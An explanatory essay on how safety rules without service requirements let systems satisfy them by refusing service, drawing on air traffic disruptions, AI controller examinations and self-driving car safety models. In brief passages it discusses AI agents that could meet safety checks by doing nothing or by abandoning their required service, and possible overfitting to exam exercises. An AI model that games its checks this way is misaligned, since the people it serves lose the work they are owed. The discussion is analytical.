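The program minimizes total delay, so ten hours of delay for one aircraft counts the same as ten minutes for each of 60. Finding the best plan is NP-hard even when the sectors and routes are fixed and the program chooses only the delays. Beiser and colleagues tested their method on small artificial cases based on real flight records. It did better than a standard optimization method and was competitive with a faster approximate one.

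The regulator judges NATS by the minutes of delay it causes, but a flight that an airline cancels adds no minutes. A five-hour delay counts as 300 minutes, while a cancellation counts as zero, although it leaves the passengers worse off. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel points out that the measure therefore badly understates the harm on days like 28 August. NATS expected a penalty of about £1.8 million for missing its delay targets in 2023, a small fraction of what the airlines paid.

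### What the requirements left out

"No corrupt data reaches a controller" is a prohibition, so a program that sends nothing satisfies it. NATS's licence also has the secondary purpose of enabling reasonable levels of traffic, and the law requires NATS to take all reasonable steps to meet demand. But these duties had little influence on the design and approval of the fallback. NATS says that manual processing was meant to maintain safety, not capacity.

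The regulator's checks had the same gap. The regulator mainly considers safety when deciding which changes to air traffic systems to audit. It chose not to audit the upgrades to FPRSA-R, partly because it correctly judged that a failure would have little effect on safety. Nobody was required to assess how many flights the UK could handle after such a failure.

The panel made 34 recommendations. Several would add a requirement to serve:

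- NATS should keep as much airspace capacity as possible available during a disruption, and keep any restrictions to a minimum.
- The regulator should consider how much traffic a fallback can carry when it chooses which systems to audit.
- The regulator should look for ways to count cancellations and knock-on delays, and strengthen the financial incentives for a service that is resilient as well as safe.
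- NATS should review which of its systems need different software in the backup.

NATS argued that having to pay for the consequences of its restrictions might make it reluctant to impose them when safety required it. The panel disagreed because it thought the law and the company's culture protected the priority of safety well. It still rejected unlimited liability, which would be out of proportion to the company's revenue. The concern is real because a large enough penalty for refusing service could make an unsafe service look cheaper. Beiser and colleagues avoid that trade-off in a formal model by keeping the capacity limit absolute, but in practice people set the limit and could be tempted to set it too high.

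NATS estimated that handling 80% of the normal load by hand would require about 200 extra staff, cost £10.75 million a year and lead to more typing errors. The panel accepted that adding these staff was not worthwhile.

Immediately after the failure, NATS added a filter to catch similar flight plans, and it installed corrected software on the night of 18 September 2023. It also began reviewing when engineers should call the manufacturer and how they learn about the connections between systems. The planned replacement for FPRSA-R, once due in 2015, is now due in 2030.

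### A reduction chosen in advance

The American cut followed a gradual loss of staff during the government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025. Controllers had to work without pay, and growing numbers stayed away. On 5 November the FAA announced that airlines would have to reduce domestic flights at 40 of the country's busiest airports. It cited staff shortages and pilots' reports of strain among controllers, and said it wanted to reduce the pressure before an accident happened. The reduction was to rise in steps to 10%, but it never exceeded 6%.

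| From | Reduction planned | Reduction in force |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November | 4% | 4% |
| 11 November | 6% | 6% |
| 13 November | 8% | 6% |
| 14 November | 10% | 6% |
| 15 November | 10% | 3% |
| 17 November | 10% | None |

The shutdown ended on 12 November, and the FAA froze the reduction at 6% that day. It then monitored how often facilities reported too few controllers. The count fell from 81 on 8 November to one on 16 November, and the FAA ended the order the next morning.

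The FAA had time to choose how much traffic to refuse, and airlines could therefore choose which flights to cancel. They could protect long-haul flights and drop short ones on routes with several daily departures. In the UK, FPRSA-R stopped all automatic processing at once, and NATS held its first conference call with customers more than three hours later. Airlines and airports told the panel that an earlier warning would have reduced the harm to passengers. NATS replied that warning customers about problems that engineers then quickly fix could cause more disruption than it prevents.

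A regulator can also refuse too much service. When the FAA announced the order, it did not publish the data behind its choice of 10%, so outsiders could not judge whether a smaller cut would have been enough. The absence of accidents doesn't show whether 10% was too much, since a complete ban on flights would also have led to no accidents.

The order also applied the same percentage to all 40 airports, although the shortage of controllers varied by place and day. A limit for each sector and time, as in Beiser and colleagues' model, would cut traffic only where there were too few controllers. A uniform percentage cancels flights at airports with enough staff and may still leave too many at understaffed ones. The FAA therefore continued to delay flights at particular facilities while the order was in force, and on some days airlines cancelled far more flights than the order required.

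## Testing AI air traffic controllers on traffic they cannot turn away

NATS and the FAA both protected aircraft in the air by reducing the number of flights. A trainee controller in a simulator examination can't do that, because the exercise determines which aircraft arrive and when. Project Bluebird has used such examinations to test AI agents, programs that decide what instructions to give aircraft. The project is a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and artificial intelligence. It reported in January 2026 that neither of the two agents it had examined passed.

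Human controllers still make these decisions in real operations. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues note in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) that current tools predict flight paths and point out possible conflicts but don't suggest what to do. KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) reports that the FAA's new AI software advises the managers who plan traffic flows and leaves controllers to keep aircraft separated.

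### A trainee examination adapted for machines

New controllers at NATS begin with a five-month course in which they work through about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. They must pass it before starting advanced training. Carvell and colleagues turned this course into an assessment for agents called Machine Basic Training.

The course is based on UK Regulation 2015/340, which sets the requirements for training controllers. A Civil Aviation Authority document, CAP 794, groups these requirements by type of air traffic control. NATS translates them into its own objectives, 39 of which it assesses in practical exercises. Controllers and instructors decided in 15 workshops which behaviours to require of a machine.

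| Competency | What instructors look for | Machine version |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Aircraft stay 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and would do so without further instructions | In scope |
| Controlling | Accurate headings, timely climbs and descents | In scope |
| Planning | Plans that allow for traffic still to come | In scope |
| Coordination | Agreements with neighbouring sectors on where and at what level each aircraft crosses the boundary | Partly in scope: the exercise fixes the agreements and the agent must keep them |
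| Communication | Correct radio phrases, good use of the frequency | Almost all out of scope |
| Human factors | Attitude to training, resilience after mistakes | Out of scope |

The safety competency requires more than keeping aircraft the minimum distances apart. At every moment, the aircraft must be separated and must remain so if the controller says nothing more. Suppose one aircraft has to climb through the level of another. A controller could clear it all the way up and plan to turn it away in time, but separation would then depend on a second instruction, which a radio failure could block. Controllers are taught instead to clear the aircraft only to a level 1,000 feet below the other until the two have passed. An aircraft in flight has no fail-safe state, but this technique keeps it safe for a while without further instructions.

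Agents can practise on the training exercises without limit, but their developers cannot see the examination exercises. Each examination consists of three 30-minute runs. An instructor watches, grades each competency on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and explains the grades in writing. A certified assessor then reads all the reports and rates each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. A small, isolated error rarely leads to failure, but a pattern of errors may. To pass, a candidate needs a satisfactory rating in every competency.

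### How the exercise supplies the traffic

Each exercise specifies when and where every aircraft appears, its route, and the level at which it must leave the sector. The agent can change an aircraft's heading, level or speed and tell it to contact the next sector, but it has no instruction that keeps an aircraft out of the sector. The exercise therefore sets the traffic floor, and the agent cannot make it false the way the idle runway controller made its own assumptions false.

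An agent that does nothing also fails on safety, because training specialists design the exercises so that some aircraft will come into conflict unless somebody intervenes.

An agent could still make its work easier by sending aircraft out through the side of the sector or leaving them at a convenient level. The coordination competency prevents this by requiring each aircraft to leave as agreed. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes two automatic measures of this. One checks whether each aircraft leaves at the right level and close enough to the right point. The other adds up the time aircraft spend outside the sector before they are due to leave it. Because every competency must be satisfactory, an agent cannot make up for missed exits by keeping aircraft further apart.

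The examination makes one generous assumption, that every agreed exit level is achievable. In real operations, a controller who cannot deliver an aircraft as agreed has to negotiate a new agreement with the next sector. The objectives include this skill, but the exercises are not meant to require it. They test whether an agent can serve all its traffic when that is possible, but not which aircraft it would delay otherwise.

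### The results of Hawk and Falcon

Hawk follows rules that its developers derived from training materials and interviews with experts. One set of rules resolves conflicts, and another shortens routes and reduces the time aircraft spend below their cruising level. Falcon represents each aircraft's plan as a series of points and levels, and uses an optimization program to search for safe, efficient plans that end at the agreed exit. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) presents both as tools that could propose instructions to human controllers, and studies how controllers judge whether to trust them.

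| Agent and date | Rated satisfactory | Rated unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Falcon did well in coordination because its developers had made the exit conditions a constraint on every plan. In Hawk's first examination, three aircraft missed their exit levels, one by so much that it affected two other sectors. The assessor remarked that Hawk had not tried to make this aircraft circle while it descended. Hawk's developers then gave exit levels higher priority and made Hawk look for conflicts earlier. In August, every aircraft left at its agreed level.

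The safety ratings depend on the stricter standard. Falcon never let two aircraft come closer than the minimum distances, but the assessor found several situations in which it had not ensured that they would stay apart. According to the comments on Hawk, it also maintained separation throughout, but it gave one unsafe instruction and failed to ensure separation six times. Counting only losses of separation would have missed all of these errors.

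Some of Hawk's improvement in the table may be specific to the exercises it was tested on. Its developers had read detailed reports on its first examination before they revised it. Carvell and colleagues refer to three examination exercises in all, which suggests that Hawk took the same ones again in August. If so, the exercises were no longer fully hidden. Keane and colleagues say that trainees can receive any of 12 versions of the assessment, and that an agent should be tested on each.

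### Do instructors agree with one another?

An assessment that relies on judgement is useful only if different instructors reach similar judgements. To test whether they do, Carvell and colleagues replayed 19 runs of about 30 minutes each, some by human trainees and some by agents, and had at least seven instructors grade each run independently.

The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they put the runs in the same order. A second measure, Kendall's W, was 0.64, but it adds little because it depends almost entirely on the average correlation and the number of raters. With seven raters and no ties, a correlation of 0.59 gives a W of 0.65. Agreement was clearly lower when Carvell and colleagues shuffled each instructor's grades at random, so the observed agreement is not due to chance. Instructors graded agents about as consistently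 as they graded trainees, even though agents sometimes control traffic in unfamiliar ways.

Carvell and colleagues call the agreement strong, but with a correlation of 0.59, instructors can still differ about individual runs. This matters when a few reports and one assessor decide the result. The large difference between Hawk's two examinations is therefore more reliable than a narrow pass or fail would be.

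### Simulating a plan before using it

Hawk and Falcon both lost marks for plans that would have worked only if everything went as expected. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath et al., 2026) proposes an agent called Mallard that would check for this weakness before issuing any instruction.

Mallard is for airspace in which aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided routes, each with a parallel lane 3.5 nautical miles to either side. If two aircraft approach head-on, each can move to the lane on its left, which puts them in lanes 7 miles apart. Each may stray up to a mile from its lane, so at least 5 miles remain between them. Lanes also reduce the number of choices Mallard has to evaluate, and an aircraft that loses radio contact continues along its lane.

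Mallard is designed to repeat the following cycle every few seconds:

1. It makes the most efficient plan for each aircraft in the sector and each one due within 15 minutes, as if there were no conflicts.
2. It simulates up to an hour of traffic under the expected conditions, with different winds and with slow pilots. It also simulates 15 minutes in which nobody receives any further instructions.
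3. If two aircraft come too close in any of these simulations, it takes the earliest conflict and assigns it to one of 36 classes, according to whether the aircraft are climbing or descending, their headings and their relative speeds.
4. Each class has a ranked list of remedies, such as changing lanes, descending, climbing or matching speeds. Mallard inserts the first remedy into the plans and simulates the whole sector again, because solving one conflict can create another.
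5. If a conflict remains, it applies another remedy, up to three in a row. If that fails, it goes back and tries the next remedy on the list.

It accepts the first plan that is safe in every simulation, even if a better one exists.

If Mallard finds no safe plan, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels, ignoring their agreed exits, and alerts a human controller. Kent and colleagues count this as a failure in their tests. Otherwise, an agent could keep aircraft apart without penalty by giving up its service requirements whenever traffic became difficult.

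Mallard is most likely to need its fallback in crowded airspace, where safe plans are harder to find, but the fallback is also least dependable there because fewer levels are unoccupied. The published algorithm doesn't simulate the fallback manoeuvre before issuing it, although it simulates every other plan. Even moderate traffic can exceed the limit of three remedies if four unrelated conflicts arise within the hour, however easy each is to solve. Kent and colleagues say that the limit can be raised, but this takes more computing time. With five possible remedies for each conflict, a search that fails at the present limit can require 156 simulations of the sector, and raising the limit by one multiplies that number by about five.

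Simulation speed could be a problem even if the search is short. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project's simulator runs a single sector at about 50 times real speed, and the simplest scenarios at up to 200 times. At those speeds, simulating an hour of traffic would take between 18 and 72 seconds, much longer than Mallard's intended cycle. Kent and colleagues suggest testing several remedies at once on different processors.

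Mallard has not yet taken the examination. Controllers and instructors who went through example scenarios found its reasoning broadly familiar. In a few simple exercises, it resolved conflicts without creating new ones. Its design assumes that pilots follow instructions, the lanes remain usable, and there is no severe weather or equipment failure. If any of these assumptions fails, a human or another tool has to take over.

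### Checking the simulated airspace

All of these results come from BluebirdDT, a *digital twin*, which is a simulation built from records of a real system and compared with them. Keane and colleagues divide the case for trusting it into four steps:

1. The stored data match the real world.
2. The replayed traffic matches the stored data.
3. The predicted flights match the replayed ones.
4. The connection to the agents, and the measures of their performance, are accurate.

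An error at any step affects all the later ones. Keane and colleagues present the steps as an outline of the evidence they need, and do not claim to have established the whole argument yet.

For the examinations, BluebirdDT has to behave like the simulator at NATS's training college. Carvell and colleagues replayed trainees' recorded runs in BluebirdDT, starting the aircraft in the same positions and giving the same instructions at the same times. Instructors had suggested that errors of up to 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically were unlikely to change the conflicts in an exercise.

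| Examination exercise | Trainee runs | Aircraft within both limits | Average horizontal error | Average vertical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 100% | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet |
| 2 | 16 | 97.9% | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet |
| 3 | 12 | 92.1% | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet |

An error that moved two aircraft apart could remove a conflict that the exercise was meant to contain, and the run would no longer test whether the agent could resolve it. The limits alone do not rule this out, because two aircraft each 2.5 miles out of place in opposite directions can be 5 miles further apart than intended, which is the entire minimum distance. The average errors are much smaller, and Carvell and colleagues checked every aircraft outside the limits by hand.

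This comparison shows that BluebirdDT behaves like the college simulator, which is a model of real flight that leaves out random variation in aircraft performance. An agent that leaves too little margin for a slow climb can therefore complete an examination without losing separation, and the instructor has to notice the error.

BluebirdDT simulates real airspace using radar records and a statistical model of how aircraft climb and descend. Pepper and colleagues compared the model's predictions with a week of real descents by the Boeing 737-800, the most common aircraft in the area. The average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for BADA, the industry's standard model. Even the smaller error, if it lasted one minute, would use up more than half of the 1,000-foot minimum vertical separation. The week was in July 2019, and Keane and colleagues say the model's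 training data come from July to September of that year. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about other seasons or later years, and it favours BluebirdDT's model over BADA, which was not fitted to local traffic.

Because a single prediction can be so far off, BluebirdDT also generates a range of possible flights. Pepper and colleagues compared how long real and simulated aircraft took to complete a descent. The shares of real and simulated aircraft that had finished by a given time differed by at most about 16 percentage points. Keane and colleagues have not set a limit for this kind of error, so the figure does not show whether the model is accurate enough.

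Errors in the simulation are especially hard to detect because Mallard makes its plans with BluebirdDT and its developers test them with the same simulator. If some aircraft climb more slowly in reality than in the simulator, an unsafe plan will look safe in both planning and testing. The backup flight-plan system at NATS had the same weakness, since it ran the same software as the main system.

### Traffic and events the tests leave out

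The examinations always include traffic, but outsiders cannot tell how much, because NATS owns the exercises and does not publish them. The exercises are also pitched at trainees in their first months. The results therefore don't show how many aircraft an hour Hawk can handle, or how its control deteriorates beyond that number. The project plans to release an open set of exercises of similar quality.

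Replaying real traffic fills only part of this gap. Aircraft outside the agent's sector follow their recorded paths, so they keep coming whatever the agent does. But flow managers had already limited that traffic to what human controllers could handle, so a replay rarely contains a serious overload. A replay also cannot show how controllers in neighbouring sectors would respond to the agent, for example by holding aircraft back when its sector becomes too busy.

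Generated scenarios can include traffic that does not appear in the records. *AirTrafficGen* (Gould, De Ath and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to create exercises with a chosen number of aircraft and conflicts. The number of conflicts matters as well as the number of aircraft, because 30 aircraft that never come near one another do not test conflict resolution. In tests with 2 to 30 aircraft, the best model, GPT-5, was nearly perfect when asked for exercises in which the aircraft stay apart. Most models did little better than chance when asked for an exact number of conflicts among ten aircraft. The method also assumes that no aircraft enters a sector within two minutes of a possible conflict. Neighbouring controllers are supposed to ensure this, so the exercises do not test what happens after a bad handover.

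Many difficult situations are missing. BluebirdDT models the airspace above London in detail from 19,500 feet upwards, but has only a simplified version of the busier airspace below, where aircraft approach and leave the airports. It does not support holding patterns, the usual way to delay an aircraft in flight. Keane and colleagues exclude emergency, military and police flights from the data. Engineers can set up a radio failure, a loss of cabin pressure or an aircraft entering the airspace without permission only by hand.

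Keane and colleagues propose a monitor that would warn an agent when live traffic no longer resembles the data behind its predictions, so that the agent could hand control back to a human controller. The agent would then stop relying on assumptions that no longer hold, but the controller would have to take over the sector just as its traffic became unusual, perhaps after hours of watching the agent handle routine traffic.

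## Self-driving cars and assumptions about other road users

A self-driving car cannot instruct other drivers the way an air traffic controller instructs pilots. When surrounded by traffic on a busy motorway, it can do nothing to stop other cars from hitting it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a car could rule out this situation only by "staying in the parking lot". They instead propose Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. RSS specifies what a car may assume about other road users and what it must do so that it never causes an accident while those assumptions hold.

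### Why test miles are not enough

Human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident about once per million hours of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think society will expect self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating this on the road would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour, and any change to the planning software would mean driving those hours again. Even a billion hours without a fatal accident would be weak evidence, because a car that averages one per billion hours has about a 37% chance of having none in that time.

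The miles may also test very little, because a car can collect them on empty roads where no other driver challenges it, just as a runway controller can pass every test in a model without requests. Simulated miles are cheaper, but a simulator that correctly predicts one driving program's accident rate can be wrong about the next program's, because the new program might make an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers in a way nobody modelled.

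### Five rules and a way to assign blame

RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Give way when necessary, even if you have the right of way.
4. Be careful where you can't see well.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

The legal idea behind assumptions about other road users is the *duty of care*, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A driver who prepared for the worst imaginable behaviour of everyone else could not drive at all, so reasonable care includes making reasonable assumptions about others.

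For each pair of road users, RSS defines a safe distance along the road and a safe distance sideways. A situation is *dangerous* when both distances are too small. Each driver must then give a *proper response*, which depends on which distance became too small last. A car that has come too close to the one ahead must brake, and a car that is moving sideways into its neighbour's path must stop moving sideways.

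Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), two cars cannot collide without first being in a dangerous situation, and they do not collide if both respond properly. If they do collide, at least one driver failed to respond properly, and RSS holds that driver responsible. Suppose a car swerves into a small gap and the car behind hits it. RSS still blames the driver who swerved, because the cars were already too close lengthwise when the swerve made them too close sideways.

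*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes this as an assume-guarantee arrangement in which each driver follows the rules and may assume that the others do. Such contracts can be circular, like those of the tower and the approach unit that both stopped work. RSS mostly avoids this by making each proper response a limit on the car's own acceleration, which the car can stay within whatever the others do.

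The limits also have to be compatible with one another. A car computes one limit for each neighbour and obeys the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that the limits could easily conflict if RSS also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, because a car in the middle of a queue might then have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

### Deriving the following distance

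The simplest case is two cars in a single lane. The rear car travels at speed v and the front car at speed u. Four more numbers describe what the drivers may do:

- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most it accelerates during that time.
- b is the least it brakes afterwards.
- B is the most the front car brakes.

In the worst case, the front car immediately starts braking at B and stops after a distance of u²/2B. The rear car keeps accelerating at a during its response time ρ, covering vρ + ½aρ² and reaching speed v + aρ. It then brakes at b and covers another (v + aρ)²/2b before it stops.

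The cars could also collide before both have stopped, so the derivation must cover the time in between. RSS assumes that b is smaller than B. If the front car is faster at the start, the gap first grows. Once the rear car is the faster one, it remains so until it stops, and the gap only shrinks. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars are stationary. It is enough for the cars to start apart and for the gap to cover the difference between their stopping distances:

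d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

The formula uses only present speeds, so the car can check it at any moment without predicting the future. A proof by induction extends the result to a whole journey. The car starts to move only when its distance is safe. Whenever the distance becomes unsafe, the proper response keeps the car from hitting anything until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof of this part of RSS, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X, and translates the model into Python code for testing in simulation.

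RSS is much more cautious than the emergency braking systems in ordinary cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), in *Vision Zero*, explain that these systems brake when the time to collision, the gap divided by the difference in speed, falls to a second or two. If the rear car drives at 10 m/s and the front car at 9.99 m/s, a two-second threshold lets the gap shrink to 2 centimetres. RSS requires about 23 metres at the same speeds, assuming that the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a one-second response time and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s².

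### What a safer assumption costs

The value of B is an assumption about the environment that the rear car cannot verify, because it has no information about how good the other car's brakes are. The table shows the effect of different values of B when both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with the same response time, acceleration and rear-car braking as before. The rear car needs 20 + 1 + 60.5 = 81.5 metres to stop. Each car is 5 metres long, and the flow is the number of cars that pass a point in one lane if all follow at exactly the required distance.

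| Assumption about the car ahead | Its stopping distance | Required gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes at up to 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | 48.2 m | 1,350 |
| Brakes at up to 8 m/s² | 25 m | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| Can stop instantly | 0 m | 81.5 m | 830 |

Preparing for an instant stop reduces traffic flow by almost 40% compared with the 6 m/s² assumption. Slowing down recovers part of the loss, because braking distances grow with the square of the speed. Under the instant-stop assumption, flow is greatest at about 26 km/h, when nearly 1,100 cars an hour can pass, but each car then takes almost three times as long to arrive.

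Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require an interpretation of the duty of care to be *sound* and *useful*. A sound interpretation agrees with how people understand the law, and a useful one lets the car drive without blocking traffic. They give the example of an interpretation that lets a car change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust their speed. This is careful but not useful, because in dense traffic the car might never change lanes. They also require that engineers can efficiently verify that a car follows the rules.

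RSS has no formula requiring a car to be useful, so in the terms used for the runway, it contains safety properties but no service guarantee. A car that stays parked always satisfies the distance rule, and RSS forbids a stationary car to start while the situation is dangerous. Its designers provide for service by choosing moderate values for the parameters, which they want regulators to set.

Better engineering can shorten the required gap without a riskier assumption about other drivers. The sample values Hasuo quotes match the middle row of the table, except that the response time is 0.3 seconds instead of one second. This reduces the gap from 56.5 to 34 metres and raises the flow to about 1,840 cars an hour. The car's developers can test its response time themselves, but they can't control other drivers' brakes.

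*Vision Zero* applies the same idea to human drivers. A system would brake gently as soon as the distance became unsafe, instead of violently at the last moment. The paper estimates that this could prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes, whereas existing systems reduce front-to-rear injury crashes by 64%. The 99% figure depends on sensors, brakes and software failing in less than 1% of dangerous situations. The paper also aims to preserve traffic flow, and contrasts its proposal with lowering a speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h, which lengthens journeys by two thirds. But a system that enforces the RSS distance would reduce flow wherever drivers now follow more closely than the formula allows.

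### When the assumption fails

Suppose the rear car follows at 48.2 metres, a distance based on the assumption that the car ahead brakes at no more than 6 m/s², but the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car accelerates for a full second, then brakes at only 4 m/s², and hits the stationary car at about 29 km/h. If it holds its speed during that second instead, it stops with 3 metres to spare. The pessimistic assumptions about the rear car leave a margin that can absorb some errors about the car in front.

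Some events exceed any plausible margin. Hasuo's example is a comet that hits the car ahead and stops it instantly. A car that runs into a stationary lorry also stops much faster than its brakes could stop it. RSS excludes such events, and the car behind is not responsible for a resulting collision, by the same reasoning that assigns blame for a reckless cut-in.

Under RSS, the car keeps its duties when another road user commits a breach, whereas a plain implication from assumptions to guarantees would release it. The fifth rule requires the car to make an evasive manoeuvre if it can do so while staying within its limits towards everybody else. To find such a manoeuvre, the car assumes that the offender will keep behaving as it does now. For example, if a neighbouring vehicle keeps drifting into its lane, the car must brake or move away, provided that this doesn't endanger a third vehicle.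 RSS does not guarantee that such a manoeuvre exists.

How a car must behave near pedestrians depends heavily on who is assumed to have priority. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority over cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a standing pedestrian who reacts within half a second, and accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s², can move half a metre before stopping. A car must therefore be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around the pedestrian. For someone running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a radius of about 15 metres, although the same calculation yields only about 5.

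When the pedestrian light at a crossing is red, a car may assume that somebody waiting on the pavement will stay there, so it need not slow down. If the person steps out while the car can still stop, it must stop, but if they step out too late for it to stop and are hit, the car is not responsible. This is a reasonable account of fault, but a city might still prefer cars to slow down near a crowded crossing.

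A car that had to allow for the fastest possible vehicle behind every fence would have to pass every fence very slowly. The fourth rule therefore adds an assumption about hidden road users, which limits the hazards the car must allow for.

### A standard for reasonable assumptions

RSS does not specify who decides what is reasonable. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) addressed part of this question in standard 2846, *Assumptions in Safety-Related Models for Automated Driving Systems*, published in April 2022 (IEEE, 2022). For a set of common driving scenarios, the standard lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model must consider. An earlier report on the draft (IEEE, 2021) gives the quantities involved, including speed, direction, rate of turning, braking capability and response time.

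The standard is meant for any safety model, including RSS. Its assumptions concern *reasonably foreseeable* behaviour, which excludes much of what is physically possible. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the purpose is to help automated vehicles drive safely without unnecessarily constraining them. Jack Weast of Intel told Fierce Electronics, in *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*, that people working on the standard had to give up the idea of perfect safety. He said a perfectly safe car could drive at no more than 5 miles per hour, or not at all.

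A car can account for every assumption on the list and still use poor values. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard covers only assumptions about motion and relies on regulators or manufacturers to refine them. The standard also leaves open how the assumptions should depend on the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive. For example, a braking limit for dry motorways may not suit a street full of bicycles.

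A later guide, number 3321 (IEEE, 2024), fills part of this gap. It describes ways to choose values for a particular scene, update them as the scene develops, and validate them by examining how the safety model behaves with them. Validation matters because a value can look sensible by itself and still make a car brake constantly or follow too closely.

Engineers can take the values from recorded traffic. They choose a scenario, decide which movements affect safety in it, and extract the range of those movements from the data. The uniD dataset is a suitable source, with recordings of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians on a university campus. This gives limits, such as a highest speed or strongest braking rate, that designers can compare with the values in their model.

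Recordings of ordinary traffic are a poor source for the most important limit in the distance formula, maximum braking, because drivers rarely brake as hard as they can. If nobody in a recording braked harder than 5 m/s², this may only mean that no emergency occurred that week, such as a child running into the road, in which case the recording would not test emergency braking. Engineers also need to look at crash records and brake tests, and decide how rare an event has to be before they leave it out.

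Even people who favour proofs disagree about leaving out rare events. In *Safe AI for CPS* (2018), Fulton and Platzer argue that a safety analysis cannot ignore a disturbance just because its probability is 5%, since it may well occur during a long drive. Their example of a car approaching an obstacle allows for every disturbance within fixed bounds. The example still has to assume those bounds, and the disturbance must be weaker than the brakes because otherwise no controller could guarantee a stop.

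IEEE's working group states that its standard does not cover errors of perception or prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A manufacturer could choose good values for its assumptions about how cyclists move and still build a car that fails to detect a cyclist.

### Caution that leaves no way through

Assuming less about how other people will behave reduces the risk of collision but can leave a robot unable to move, which Trautman and Krause called the *freezing robot problem* in 2010. A robot crossing a crowd predicts where each person might go and looks for a path that avoids all those places. The predictions become less certain the further ahead they reach, so the areas to avoid grow and merge. In a dense enough crowd, these areas cover every way forward, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours.

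A robot can fail to find a path through a crowd even if it gets better at predicting each person separately. Suppose three people walk side by side down a corridor towards a robot, and it predicts exactly where each would go if the corridor were otherwise empty. Their paths fill the whole width, so it finds no gap. But the people would see the robot and move aside, as they would for another person. The robot doesn't account for this because it treats their movements as independent of its own.

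Trautman and Krause address this by predicting the movements of the people and the robot together. Their model, called interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a range of likely paths for each person and for the robot. It then assigns low probability to combinations of paths that bring any two of them, people or robot, too close together. In most of the combinations that remain likely, everyone gives way a little, and the robot follows its path from one of these likely combinations.

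They and two colleagues later tested the idea in 488 runs in a university cafeteria and published the results in 2015. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative version. Assuming no cooperation is more cautious, but it did not make the robot safer in this setting, where a robot that stops or turns abruptly in a crowd is also an obstacle.

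The expectation that people will cooperate is an assumption about the environment, and it can fail. A person looking at a phone may not move aside, so a planner that relies on people noticing it needs some way to stop in time. Drivers may also stop making room for self-driving cars once they learn that the cars always yield. Recordings made before that change would overstate how cooperative people are.

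RSS handles cooperation more cautiously, through rules that leave time to stop. At a junction, a car without priority may pull out if the approaching car can still brake comfortably. The approaching driver then has to slow down, but only as much as the proper response requires. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this crucial in dense traffic, where a car that waited for an empty road might never get through. However, neither approach guarantees progress, and vehicles that stop in traffic can create new dangers.

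### Does this count as "provably safe"?

RSS has become an example in a wider debate about whether engineers can prove that AI systems are safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of an AI system supply three things:

- A *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable.
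- A verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check.

In contract terms, the world model is the environment assumption and the specification is the guarantee. The proof holds only to the extent that the world model is accurate. For RSS, the world model consists of the equations of motion, the limits on braking and acceleration, and the rules that other road users follow.

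Supporters of safety proofs cite self-driving cars as evidence that such proofs can work for machines that move among people. An early version of the argument claimed that if all cars obeyed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), they would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. Critics replied that this was false because a road may be more slippery than the car expects, the software may misread the layout of a junction, and pedestrians are not bound by RSS. The claim's author then changed "have accidents" to "cause accidents".

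The corrected claim is easier to defend, but it concerns blame rather than injury. Critics say that people care about whether anyone gets hurt, and that assigning blame does not prevent an injury. Defenders reply that no machine can prevent every accident it might be involved in without controlling everyone else. They argue that society keeps traffic tolerably safe by giving each participant duties, so a proof that a car fulfils its duties is worth having. This argument is persuasive as long as the duties are demanding enough. A car that drove at full speed past a crowd of children on the pavement might be blameless under badly chosen parameters.

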